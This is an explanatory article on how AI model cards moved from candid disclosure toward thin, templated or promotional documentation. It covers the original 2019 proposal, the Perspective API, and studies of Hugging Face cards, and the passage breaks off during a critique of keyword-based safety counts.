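# How AI model documentation moved from disclosure toward marketing

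## What was a model card meant to tell its reader?

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an artificial intelligence (AI) model to describe what the model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. Researchers at Google proposed the format in 2018 as a short, candid record. Model cards have since become the front page of millions of models on public download sites, and large AI companies publish similar but much longer documents when they release a product. These pages also help attract users, which raises the question of how much they still inform readers.

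A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from data rather than from hand-written rules. A training procedure runs through many examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs are right often enough. The person or organisation that trains and releases the model is its developer. A deployer uses someone else's model in a product or service, such as a newspaper's comment filter or a start-up's photo app. Deployers often get models from a hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where developers upload models and other people download them. Many models on a hub are fine-tuned, meaning that somebody trained an existing model further, usually for a narrower job. To compare models, developers run them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers, and report the scores.

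A model file holds only numbers, so a deployer learns very little by opening it. Running the model on one's own data helps more, but this requires labelled examples representative of the eventual users and someone who knows how to test. Even extensive testing cannot establish exactly what data the developer used. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a proposal from IBM Research, described the gap between data scientists who build AI services and businesses that lack the expertise to judge them. Its authors feared a "market for lemons", the economist George Akerlof's term for a market in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad, so sellers of good ones gain little from their quality. Documentation is the obvious way to give buyers the information they lack, but it only helps if they can believe it.

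### The proposal

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues started from failures that people had discovered only after models were released. Commercial face recognition systems had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. She and other researchers went on to show how much more often such systems erred on darker-skinned women. The documentation for public models at the time contained very little that could have warned anyone. Mitchell and colleagues therefore asked that every released model come with a record of one to two pages, divided into nine sections. The right-hand column below gives the contents of their first example, a card for a model that detects smiles.

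| Section | What the developer should state | In the smile-detector card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built it, when, which version, what type | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018, version 1, a convolutional neural network |
| Intended use | Purposes, users, out-of-scope uses | Fun apps, aids for blind people, finding smiling photos; unsuitable for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Groups, instruments and surroundings that may change performance | Gender and age tested; skin type, camera and lighting relevant but untested |
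| Metrics | Measures, thresholds, uncertainty | Four error rates with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets and the reason for choosing them | The test part of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos, as a "basic proof-of-concept" |
| Training data | The same detail where possible, otherwise the mix of groups | The training part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations | Charts by gender, by age and by both together |
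| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, mitigations | Public figures only; no new information inferred |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps and further tests | No data on race or skin type; only two gender categories |

According to Google's *Model Cards*, a later page on the format, the company's cards still contain "some of the same categories" as in 2018.

The proposal centers on disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting test results for separate groups or conditions instead of one average. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted results for combinations of groups, and they explained why with a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma Degraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges observed that the company hired many women and many Black people, and saw no case. But the women it hired were white secretaries and the Black people were men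 in the factory, so the total for either group hid the fact that Black women had no chance of a job. An average over test photos can likewise hide a group on which the model does badly. Smaller groups also make each figure less certain, so they asked for confidence intervals, which give the range within which a result would plausibly move if one repeated the test on a new sample.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" drew on warning labels on food and toys for its section on out-of-scope uses. One of its sample warnings reads "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one). A deployer with a product for short messages could tell from that warning that the model was unsuitable.

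### What the smile detector's card was good for

CelebA's photos carry labels for attributes such as "smiling", "male" and "young". From these Mitchell and colleagues calculated four error rates for each group:

- The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling.
- The false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it labels as not smiling.
- The false discovery rate is the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong.
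- The false omission rate is the share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong.

The model gives each face a score, and the authors counted anything above 0.5 as a smile. At that threshold, all four overall error rates lay between 4% and 14%. But the false discovery rate is much higher for older men than for the other groups, so many of the older men the model labels as smiling are not. Men as a whole also have a higher false negative rate, which means the model misses more of their real smiles. A reader who saw only the overall range would probably think the model decent and not learn of these differences.

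The mix of photographs may partly explain why the false discovery rate is higher for men. About 40% of the men in CelebA's test photos are smiling, against 56% of the women, based on the counts in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition* (2020). Suppose a detector had a false positive rate and a false negative rate of 8% each for both sexes. Among the men it would produce some 370 false smiles and 2,846 true ones, a false discovery rate of 11.5%. Among the women the figures would be 428 and 6,341, or 6.3%. The men's rate would be nearly double only because a smaller share of them are smiling. This can't fully explain the men's worse results, because their false negative rate is also higher, and that rate does not depend on how many people smile. A deployer whose users smile more or less than celebrities do should still expect a different false discovery rate, which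 it can work out from all four rates but not from accuracy alone. A separate smile classifier in the same paper got 90.7% of older men and 92.1% of older women right, averaged over smiling and unsmiling faces, a difference that few people would change a product plan over.

After reading the card, the start-up with the photo app might fine-tune the model on more pictures of older men, as the authors suggest, so that it labels fewer unsmiling men as smiling. This looks better than raising the threshold, which would also reduce those errors but make the model miss more real smiles, when it already misses more of men's. The engineers would also learn that nobody had tested the model by skin type, and could run that test before launch. A company hoping to read the mood of job applicants would learn that the card rules out emotion detection, because annotators had labelled how a face looked and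 could not know what the person felt.

### A card for a product in use

The second example concerned Perspective API, a real service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores online comments for "toxicity" from 0 to 1. Publishers such as the *New York Times* have used it to help moderate discussions. (It will close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.) *Pinpointing the Bias*, a Google teaching page, recounts that the toxicity model did well on its test data, but users found that it flagged harmless comments containing identity terms. In an example from Jigsaw's slides, a sentence announcing the start of the Gay and Lesbian Film Festival scored 0.82.

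For the card, Mitchell and colleagues put identity terms into template sentences, some toxic and some harmless, and measured how well the model told them apart. Their measure, pinned AUC, is based on the "area under the curve", the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect model gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. Pinned AUC measures this for comments that mention one group, mixed with comments about others. The card's charts show low values for "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual" in version 1 and much more even performance across terms in version 5. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) indicates the size of the change, with "homosexual" going from 0.85 in version 1 to 0.98 in version 6.

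Printing the weak results was candid up to a point, but version 5 was already current, and a developer loses little by admitting a fault it has already repaired. Before-and-after comparisons are also a familiar way to sell things. The repair was less complete than the charts suggested. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) reported that the bias had shrunk by version 6 but not disappeared, and the paper on pinned AUC showed that this measure can hide a known bias when the test data for one term are lopsided. Both papers appeared within about two months of the conference where Mitchell and colleagues presented their proposal.

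That August, *Google's Hate Speech Detection A.I. Has a Racial Bias Problem* (Vanian, 2019) reported on a study in which Perspective labelled tweets in African-American English as toxic. The example card was unlikely to catch this because its test varied the names of groups but not dialect, though the card did warn that its synthetic sentences covered only a small set of very specific comments. Oddly, Jigsaw's chief operating officer, Dan Keyserling, replied in an email that, by Vanian's paraphrase, pointed to model cards as part of a technique for mitigating bias. A card can report bias, and writing one may prompt a developer to look for it, but publishing it does not change the model's scores. Seven months after model cards were proposed, a company was already offering their existence as reassurance.

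The longer record is mixed. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. They credit Jigsaw with publishing model cards and its own bias failures, which few commercial providers do. They also found that Jigsaw retrained the model silently, with no log of changes and no way for users to stay on a fixed version, so users could not be sure that a published result still described the model in service. In one case they cite, rescoring a widely used set of test prompts with a later version cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. The service read only the first 501 characters of a text, and the published documentation omitted this limit, although Mitchell and colleagues had used a similar restriction to illustrate an out-of-scope use. Even the definition in the 2019 card was unreliable. It describes a toxic comment as rude,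 disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make you leave the discussion, but the instructions for the people labelling the training data required only one of the two.

### How much rested on the author's honesty

Model cards had two close relatives, both weakened by their reliance on creators to report on their own work. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) set out seven groups of questions for people who create datasets. The idea came from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. Gebru and colleagues stated that datasheets don't prove what a dataset contains. When they tried out their questions on product teams, the teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions that were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread those questions among the other sections. Model cards do have a separate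 section of this kind. IBM's FactSheets covered finished AI services, which may combine several models. Arnold and colleagues modeled them on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a supplier gives written assurance, often based on its own tests, that a product meets a standard. They worried that suppliers would choose test conditions that made the service look good, so they wanted fixed metrics and conditions, and a rule that a supplier may add results to a FactSheet but never remove any.

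Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that the usefulness and accuracy of a card "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results, whether intended or not, and they recommended outside audits and adversarial testing as well. Their rules still let a company withhold proprietary training techniques and, where the training data are proprietary, give only basic details about the mix of groups in the data. There are fair reasons for this, and perhaps no company would have adopted a stricter proposal. But the reader cannot tell whether a gap in the card means that the developer does not know the answer or does not wish to give it. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration complained in *AI System Disclosures* (2024) that when developers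 decide for themselves what to include, it is hard to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns".

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that organisations would use model cards to compare candidate models and decide which to adopt. If readers choose this way, a card's writer has a reason to make the model look good. A card is also supposed to accompany a model only after a review has found that the likely benefits outweigh the risks, so its writer is describing a model that the developer has already decided to release.

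### Telling disclosure from promotion

Two tests help separate disclosure from promotion. The first is whether someone other than the developer can check the statement, and the second is whether it could have turned out unfavourable. Disclosure passes both because it is specific enough to check and can change a reader's decision, including to the developer's disadvantage. Promotional language makes a model more attractive without giving the reader anything to check. Both tests have a basis in the original proposal, where Mitchell and colleagues asked for public test datasets, so that third parties could use them, and for test data that include "challenging cases" as well as typical ones.

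The toxicity card has an example of each under a single heading. Its section on ethical considerations lists community, transparency and inclusivity among the values that guide the work on Perspective. No test could disprove that claim, and no developer would have written the opposite. According to the same section, the model ignores a user's history when it scores a comment. That is a definite property and a real limitation, because a remark between old friends gets the same score as one from a stranger. The card's account of the training data is harder to classify. It names Wikipedia and the *New York Times* among the sources, which is fairly specific, but the data are proprietary, so an outsider has to take the description on trust.

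A good result also tells the reader less if the developer would have left out a bad one. Suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks and publishes only the best three. Every figure is true and anyone can check it, but together they tell the reader much less than they seem to. Google's software for producing model cards allows this kind of selection. *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* (2020) explains that a card's creator can choose which metrics and graphs to display. It suggests using that freedom to show where a model underperforms, but nothing requires creators to do so.

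A model card can be both attractive and honest. A high score on a difficult public benchmark, for example, informs a deployer and also wins a customer. The people who designed these documents counted on that appeal. Arnold and colleagues expected suppliers to gain a competitive advantage by earning consumers' trust, and Gebru and colleagues listed among the benefits of a datasheet that its creators could distinguish themselves by their transparency. Because even a single sentence can both inform and promote, the tests have to be applied to particular statements and to the choice of what to leave out.

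## How did model cards change as Hugging Face grew?

Hugging Face, which runs the largest public hub for AI models, probably did more than anyone else to spread model cards, by relabelling a file that programmers write anyway. A software project usually includes a text file called a README, which explains what the project does and how to run it. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes how Hugging Face shows each model's README on the model's page under the label "Model Card". The paper's search of GitHub, a general site for sharing code, suggests how much the label mattered. It found only 23 READMEs that recognisably followed Mitchell and colleagues' proposal, plus one project that used Google's Model Card Toolkit. Hugging Face had more than 32,000 "model cards" by October 2022, but that number includes every README, whatever its contents.

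### From a shared folder to the author's own page

In 2020 Hugging Face kept model cards in one folder of Transformers, its open-source library for running language models. To add a card, an author normally made a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers had to accept. In December 2020 the company moved every card into the repository of the model it described. Hugging Face's *Migrate cards from this repo to model repos on huggingface.co* gives "consistency and scalability" as the reasons. From then on, an author could create a card with a button on the model's page, and no one else had to review it first.

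*Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub* (Schölzel, 2024) dates the move of model cards into the model repositories to December 2021 in one passage and December 2020 in another. Hugging Face's forum confirms the 2020 date. Its post *About the Model cards category* says that all cards "now live inside" the model repositories, and the related-topics list under another thread, *Tips for Debugging Model Cards* (2020), dates that post to 10 December 2020.

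The move also changed who could correct a card. Before it, anyone could propose an edit to a file in the shared folder. The new site had no pull requests at first, so a reader who spotted a mistake had to tag the author in a forum post. Hugging Face added pull requests later, but the card still belonged to the model's owner. In *Building out the model card*, two of the company's research interns ask the owner of a popular model whether they may add to its card.

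The cards that moved in 2020 already varied in how much they disclosed. The card for SlavicBERT, a language model for Bulgarian, Czech, Polish and Russian, was a single paragraph on the model's size and training text, with no test results or limitations. A Danish model's card was largely a printout of the model's internal layers. The card for GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019, was much more candid. Hugging Face's *Migrate model card from transformers-repo* records that the company's staff wrote it to supplement OpenAI's own card with specific examples of bias. The staff had the model continue "The White man worked as a" and "The Black man worked as a", and printed the results. The first list included a plumber and a journalist, and the second included a slave. They gave the code and the random seed so that readers could repeat the experiment, and warned that the bias would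 affect every fine-tuned version. The card meets both of the tests for disclosure above, because anyone can check it and it makes the model look bad. Its writers may have been more candid because they had not built the model.

Some of the earliest cards on the hub were technical notes of a few lines, so there was never a time when every card followed the 2019 proposal.

### Metadata, templates and ready-made warnings

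A hub card has two parts, the text and, above it, a block of metadata made up of short labelled entries that software can read. These include the licence, the language, the training datasets and the base model (the model that the author fine-tuned). Visitors can filter the hub by these entries, so leaving them blank makes a model harder to find. Hugging Face's documentation describes an entry for the thumbnail image shown when somebody shares the page on social media, but none for limitations or out-of-scope uses.

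Software soon began writing part of the model card. In June 2021, Hugging Face adapted Trainer, the training tool in Transformers, to publish a finished model to the hub with its training metrics, according to the company's *release notes* (2021). Many other libraries now fill in metadata when a user uploads a model.

In December 2022 Hugging Face released a new model card template, the *Model Card Guidebook* and a tool for writing cards without programming. One of the guidebook's three authors was Margaret Mitchell, the first author of the original model card proposal. The template has sections for out-of-scope uses, bias, risks and limitations, and it asks for disaggregated evaluation. A full card is demanding to write because, according to Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*, it needs a developer, a project organiser and a "sociotechnic", someone such as a lawyer or ethicist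 who understands how technology affects society. One person may fill more than one role, and someone working alone has to fill all three. The *Annotated Model Card Template* also acknowledges that authors mostly use the evaluation section to report aggregate benchmark scores.

The guidebook team asked eight people, among them two engineers, a lawyer and an executive assistant, how they read and write model cards. Hugging Face's *User Studies* reports that these people read the section on bias, risks and limitations second and found it the hardest to write. In response, the team added default text for that section to its tool, based on the type of model and on the existing cards of much-downloaded models. The team also used its templates to generate cards for the 200 most downloaded models on the hub.

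Default text gets more cards written, as the team reported. But a deployer can't learn anything about a specific model from a warning that fits every text generator, or tell whether anyone looked for faults in that model. GPT-2's card was useful because someone had run the model and recorded the results.

Hugging Face did not require any of this. Its course for beginners, *Building a model card*, states that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models" and that authors may leave sections out. No one checked what authors uploaded, either. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, downloaded every README on the hub as it stood in December 2025. Fourteen of the files, totaling 56.5 gigabytes, contained a model's parameters instead of documentation. These were obviously accidents, but a crude check on file size would have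 caught them.

### What authors did with the format

The best evidence on change over time comes from Schölzel, who collected the full edit histories, up to 30 September 2023, of repositories with at least three likes. The hub keeps every saved edit, so these histories show what a card contained on any date in that period. Schölzel left out one user, TheBloke, who had uploaded a huge number of compressed language models. Cards grew longer from about the middle of 2023. The share with a heading about risk, bias, limitations, safety or ethics rose from 10% to only 15–20% over three years. The share that named training data in the metadata fell from about 40% in 2021 and 2022 to about 30%. Only 2–3% mentioned carbon emissions, although researchers had been offering tools to measure them since 2019.

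Even the modest rise in risk headings may overstate how much more card authors wrote about risks. Schölzel's program looked for certain words in headings and did not examine the text underneath. The 2022 template includes the heading "Bias, Risks, and Limitations", so an author who imports the template and fills in nothing still counts as having a risk section. Bajcsy and Keyrouz had the same problem when they compared the headings of hub cards with a draft documentation standard. One of their examples matched the draft in five places, including "Out-of-Scope Use", yet its title was still the template's placeholder, "Model Card for Model ID". Imported headings and instructions also make a card longer. Schölzel suggested, without claiming to show it, that the tools released in December 2022 might explain why cards grew.

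He also found that authors rarely revise a finished card, based on a preliminary analysis that he did not publish in full and a closer look at a few repositories. If this is right, a card describes the model as it was on the day of its release and seldom includes faults that users discover later.

His sample is also better documented than the hub as a whole. Just under 90% of his repositories had a card throughout the period. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) counted all 74,970 models on the hub on 1 October 2022 and found cards for only 32,111, but the models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Popular models therefore usually had cards, and most of the models without them were rarely downloaded.

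### From a base model to its descendants

By 2025 the hub was about 25 times as large. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models, 67% of which had a card. The mean card length was 3,576 characters (about 436 words), and the median was 2,073 characters (238 words). Half of all cards would therefore fill about half a printed page or less, whereas Mitchell and colleagues had asked for one to two pages. The longest file had over 18 million characters but adds only about 15 to the mean, so most of the gap between mean and median must come from a larger number of long cards.

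Laufer and colleagues then used the metadata to build family trees, in which each base model is the parent of the models made from it. On average, the parent's card was about twice as long as the child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of the descendants' cards contained the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These phrases appeared on the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters (small add-ons that modify a model), but not on those of merged or compressed models. Laufer and colleagues infer that the wording comes from fine-tuning software.

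They summarise this as "documentation thins", which fairly describes model families but is easy to misread as a trend over time. They compared generations within a single snapshot, so a child in one family may have been uploaded in 2023 and a parent in another in 2025. The children's cards are also short only in comparison with their parents'. If the parent's card is twice as long and the difference is 5,000 characters, the child's card must average about 5,000 too, which is more than the average for the whole hub. A short card can also be reasonable when it links to the parent's, as Hugging Face was already asking authors to do in 2020. But fine-tuning changes how a model behaves, so a deployer cannot learn from the parent's card whether the new version still refuses dangerous requests or works in Polish.

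The cards of derived models can also get inherited information wrong. In about 15% of the parent-child pairs, the child's card stated a different licence from the parent's, and the new terms tended to be looser. Google's Gemma licence, for example, prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. When descendants of Gemma models state another licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has these conditions. A deployer who filters the hub for permissive licences may well pick a model whose uploader had no right to offer it under those terms.

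### How newcomers shift the averages

Average disclosure can fall without any author becoming less open, if newcomers disclose less than existing authors do. This is called a composition effect. For example, if existing authors name their training data in 40% of cards and newcomers do so in 20%, the average will fall from 40% to 30% once newcomers have uploaded as many models as everybody before them. Schölzel's measure also fell from 40% to 30%. In 2022 the number of models on the hub was doubling every 22 weeks, so such a change could have happened in less than half a year, although the number of liked models, which made up his sample, may have grown more slowly.

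Two of Schölzel's observations make this explanation more plausible. Activity on the hub rose sharply from about September 2022, around the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion and shortly before ChatGPT's release. And if authors rarely revise old cards, nearly all changes in the averages must come from new models. His figures can't show whether those models came from new people or from established authors who had become less careful.

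*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that the mix of model publishers on Hugging Face changed. It draws on 2,875 of the most downloaded models, labeled by hand and weighted by downloads. Companies' models fell from 69.2% of downloads in the period up to 2022 to 37.0% in 2025, while individual users' models rose from 16.5% to 38.7%. Over the same period, the share of downloads that went to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% to 39.8%.

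The shift from companies to other uploaders can explain much of this fall, but not all of it. Even if every company disclosed its data and nobody else did, the overall rate would have dropped only as much as the companies' share did, by 32 percentage points. It actually dropped by nearly 40, so disclosure must also have changed within the groups. Perhaps the same companies began to withhold more, or perhaps the mix of companies shifted from open to secretive ones, since Google, Meta and OpenAI lost ground on the hub while the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen gained it.

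The share of models with a card rose from under half in 2022 to two-thirds in 2025, even as hobbyists were arriving in large numbers. If newcomers are less inclined to write documentation, as seems likely, something else must have been producing the cards.

### Promotion, automation and neglect

Software probably generated much of the text in model cards as Hugging Face grew. In the 1.58 million cards that Bajcsy and Keyrouz processed, the most common words are "information", "needed", "model" and "optional", in that order. They don't explain why the first two rank so high, but the most likely reason is that the card template marks each empty field "More Information Needed". The template also labels many fields "optional". Hugging Face now automates more of the writing. Its *Model(s) Release Checklist* has a button that fills a new card with placeholders, and it also invites authors to let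 a coding agent write the card for them.

An untouched placeholder is also a sign of neglect, because a program inserted it and nobody replaced it. Neglect also explains the stale cards and the 753,881 models that had no README in December 2025. This is bad for deployers, but it isn't marketing, because empty fields don't attract users. "More Information Needed" is arguably better than a stock paragraph on bias, since it at least shows the reader that the author supplied nothing.

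Promotion is different because it takes effort, and the evidence for it from the hub is weak. Hugging Face's advice to authors has changed in tone. In 2020 it asked for a card so that everyone would know what a model can do and what its limitations and biases are. Hugging Face now opens its release checklist by promising that a good release can "boost your model's visibility and impact", and explains that visits and likes move a model up the Trending list. It still asks for limitations and biases, as the last of six things to cover. But a launch checklist would naturally focus more on publicity than the older instructions for uploading files did, and neither document shows how authors actually write their cards.

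No published study appears to have coded the tone of hub cards over time. Researchers have counted characters, headings, links and particular words, but these counts don't distinguish a promotional claim from a test result. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what popular models have in common, relies on similar features. It also examined 18 popular cards, and a keyword check found explicit material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. The sample is small, and a keyword can match a stock paragraph as easily as a real finding, but the result doesn't support the idea that popular cards leave out warnings. Showing a drift towards promotion would require comparing cards written by the same people in 2020 and 2025 to see how much of the content a reader could check.

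## What do hub model cards contain, and what do they leave out?

Most model cards on Hugging Face give the type of model and something about its training. Far fewer describe where the model fails or what it shouldn't be used for. Researchers have found this pattern repeatedly since 2022, but their figures vary widely. In one study 0.3% of cards had a section on ethics, and in another 75% had something on safety. Much of that variation comes from differences in what each team counted.

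### Cards from 2022

In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) compared model cards with ordinary documentation. They examined 132 documents: 50 cards from Hugging Face, cards from the 24 GitHub projects that recognisably used the format, 28 cards from companies, and 30 GitHub READMEs that never mention model cards.

Raters disagreed too much about how well a document covered a topic, so the researchers settled for 22 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the document names out-of-scope uses. Even then, agreement between raters was only moderate in the second round of trials, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers clarified the three most disputed questions, which raised agreement on those to 0.73, and one author then rated everything. A "yes" means only that the document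 mentions the topic, so the information may still be incomplete or wrong.

Of the 22 kinds of information, 18 appeared in fewer than half of the documents. Only 32% named out-of-scope uses, and only 35% discussed bias or ethics. Fewer than 10% supported that discussion with a measurement.

On average, Hugging Face model cards contained about as much as GitHub READMEs that never mention model cards. Ethics rarely came up in either group, and only one of the 50 Hugging Face cards discussed it. Cards whose writers had chosen the format themselves did better, with company cards scoring highest on 11 of the 22 questions and GitHub model cards on eight. But the plain READMEs did at least as well as both of these groups at explaining what a model is for and how to run it. These results also don't show that the format itself improves documentation, since people who choose it probably already care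 more about documentation.

A document could also earn a "yes" with very little information. One Hugging Face card described its model as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" (BERT is a widely used type of language model). This counted as describing the text the model is meant for, although it leaves unclear whether the model works on tweets as well as newspaper articles. In its card for PeopleNet, which finds people, bags and faces in images, the chip company Nvidia warns that the model may miss objects that are smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, more than 20% hidden, or in dark lighting. A shop that wants to count customers with a ceiling camera could check each of those conditions before installing anything. Another 45 of the 132 documents linked to an academic paper without summarising its main points, which is little help to a deployer who can't read such papers.

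For *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues randomly sampled 378 of the 21,902 non-empty model cards on Hugging Face on 4 July 2022. Two of the researchers sorted each card's sections into the categories of the 2019 model card proposal and checked whether the text fitted its heading. Of the sampled cards, 93.7% had a section with basic details of the model, 57.7% had one on training data and 52.4% had one on intended use, but only 6.9% had one on metrics. Sections on ethical considerations and on caveats and recommendations each appeared in 0.3%.

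Only one of the 378 cards sampled (0.3%) had a section on ethical considerations. The true share on the hub could plausibly have been as high as 1.5%, which is still very small. One of the cards without such a section belonged to a model that writes tweets in the style of Mike Pence, the former US vice president, even though imitating a real person raises ethical questions.

Many sections had a heading but no text. The section on intended use was empty in 31% of the cards, and the section on training data was empty in 30.2%. These appear to be shares of all 378 cards. If so, more than half of the headings on each subject had no text under them. Software that inserts headings for the author to fill in would produce this pattern.

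The largest early study, *What's documented in AI?*, covers all 32,111 cards that were on the hub on 1 October 2022. Its team, which included Hugging Face staff, used a program to categorize the cards' sections by searching headings and text for keywords. The team then estimated how fast each kind of section was becoming more or less common. The last column below gives that change for all cards, in percentage points.

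| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models | Change per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% | +0.23 |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% | −0.28 |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% | −0.08 |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% | −0.17 |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% | +0.02 |

Most training sections in model cards did not describe the data used to train the model. Of the cards with a training section, 32.7% described the data, or about 24% of all cards, while 39.5% listed settings such as the number of passes through the data. These settings help someone who wants to repeat the training, but a deployer can't use them to find out whether the training data included medical records or Polish text.

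Of the 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 contained stock text from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two tools that train a model and write part of its card. That leaves 97 cards, or 0.3% of all cards studied, whose authors may have written the section themselves. The stock text includes an estimate of the carbon emissions from training that particular model, so it is more useful than a stock warning about bias.

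### Why limitations sections were becoming rarer

Sections on limitations, evaluation, citation, uses and how to get started were all becoming less common in 2022. The share of cards with a limitations section was falling at a rate of about 15 percentage points a year, which *What's documented in AI?* describes as "an increasing reluctance to address the limitations of models".

The data don't show that people writing model cards were reluctant to disclose a model's faults. The team controlled for the type of model, such as text or audio, but not for who had written the card, so an influx of newcomers who wrote thinner cards could explain the whole fall. Training tools that upload a card with little more than a list of settings could also explain it, which is quite likely given the rise in training sections.

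The fall and the modest rise in risk headings that Schölzel found can both be right if unpopular models lowered the average in 2022 and the new template later increased the number of headings. His sample left out models with fewer than three likes and ran to September 2023, well after the template had appeared.

### What authors wrote about limitations

The same team grouped the sentences in the limitations sections by topic. About 30% of these sections mentioned limits of the training data, 27% mentioned limits of the model, and 11.6% contained a disclaimer. These shares add up to about 69%, so at least three in ten limitations sections covered none of the three topics. Only about 5% of all cards had a limitations section that discussed the data, and slightly fewer had one that discussed the model.

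Some of these statements are specific. One card for a summarisation model says the summary may leave out anything after the first 1,024 tokens, so a deployer with long reports knows to split them up or choose another model. Other statements would fit almost any model. A typical one warns that the training data is unfiltered internet text that may contain "all sorts of biases", without saying which biases the author found or whether the author looked for any.

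Disclaimers also vary in how useful they are. A statement that a medical model "should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool" rules out a specific use and could change a hospital's decision, although it gives no error rate. Another common disclaimer states that anyone who deploys the model is responsible for reducing the risks, but doesn't describe what those risks are.

Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of the cards' limitations sections had a disclaimer, compared with 11.6% on the hub as a whole. These sections were also more likely than those on the hub as a whole to discuss the data (51.4%) and the model (54.0%), so the disclaimers weren't simply replacing information. Many of these models came from large organisations, which may have added disclaimers because they have lawyers and more to lose.

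Evaluation sections tended to report one score for the whole test set instead of separate scores for different groups, so they would rarely have revealed a problem like the one the smile detector had with older men.

### Cards in 2025 and 2026

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, December 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and the documentation of five leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3. It found 947 different section names, about nine per document. Usage information appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and the licence under eight. A person can usually guess that "Getting started" and "How to run" mean the same thing, but anyone writing a program to compare hundreds of models has to anticipate all 97 names.

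They also rated whether each of the 100 cards covered a topic in detail, only mentioned it, or left it out. More than 90% at least mentioned the model's architecture, computing requirements and test results. About 65% at least mentioned safety evaluation, and about 60% did so for bias and for out-of-scope uses, but the cards often gave no detail on these topics. Only about 20% addressed interpretability, which is how people can understand the way a model reaches its outputs.

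These rates are much higher than those from 2022, but cards may not have improved that much. Nine in ten cards in the sample report test results, so the sample is probably much better documented than the hub as a whole. Even brief mentions also counted towards these rates.

Mamirov and colleagues assessed a further 50 models, including closed ones. A search tool collected public documentation for each model, and three language models graded it against a scorecard. The models lost the most points on deceptive behaviour, 148 of a possible 200 (4 per model). They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) and 116 of 200 on child safety. The method cost under three dollars for all 50 models, but if the search tool misses a document, the developer loses points for something it did publish. The ranking of topics also depends on their weights, because the 50 models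 can lose at most 50 points on a topic worth 1 point per model.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. (Open-weight models have parameters that anyone can download.) Of these 500 models, 498 (99.6%) had a card and 425 stated a licence. The paper reports that 376 (75.2%) had "safety-specific fields", though the method it describes is a keyword search.

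They also looked for acceptable use policies, which list the uses a developer prohibits, and found references to one for 106 models (21.2%). They did not count Alibaba's policy for its Qwen models, because it does not appear in the cards or the licences. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so including them would nearly double the figure. Leaving them out makes sense if the aim is to measure what readers can learn from a card, since a deployer who relies on a Qwen card would not learn that the policy exists. Most of the 500 models (61.4%) had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which do not limit what people can use a model for.

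A use policy can't replace a section on out-of-scope uses. The policies for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models prohibit illegal and deceptive uses regardless of how well the models perform. But a model can be unsuitable for a legal use. For example, a school that wants to grade essays with a model needs to know whether it grades them accurately, and the policies' prohibitions don't provide that information.

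### Why a keyword match is not a safety disclosure

Chae and colleagues took their keywords from a risk framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and sorted them into twelve categories. A card counted towards a category if it contained at least one of the words. Many of the words have ordinary meanings that have nothing to do with safety:

- "Capabilities" counts towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and also towards information security.
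- Any word that begins with "environment" counts towards environmental impacts, so a card that tells users to set up a software environment would match.
- "Synthetic" counts towards obscene and abusive content, although many cards use it for training data that another model generated.
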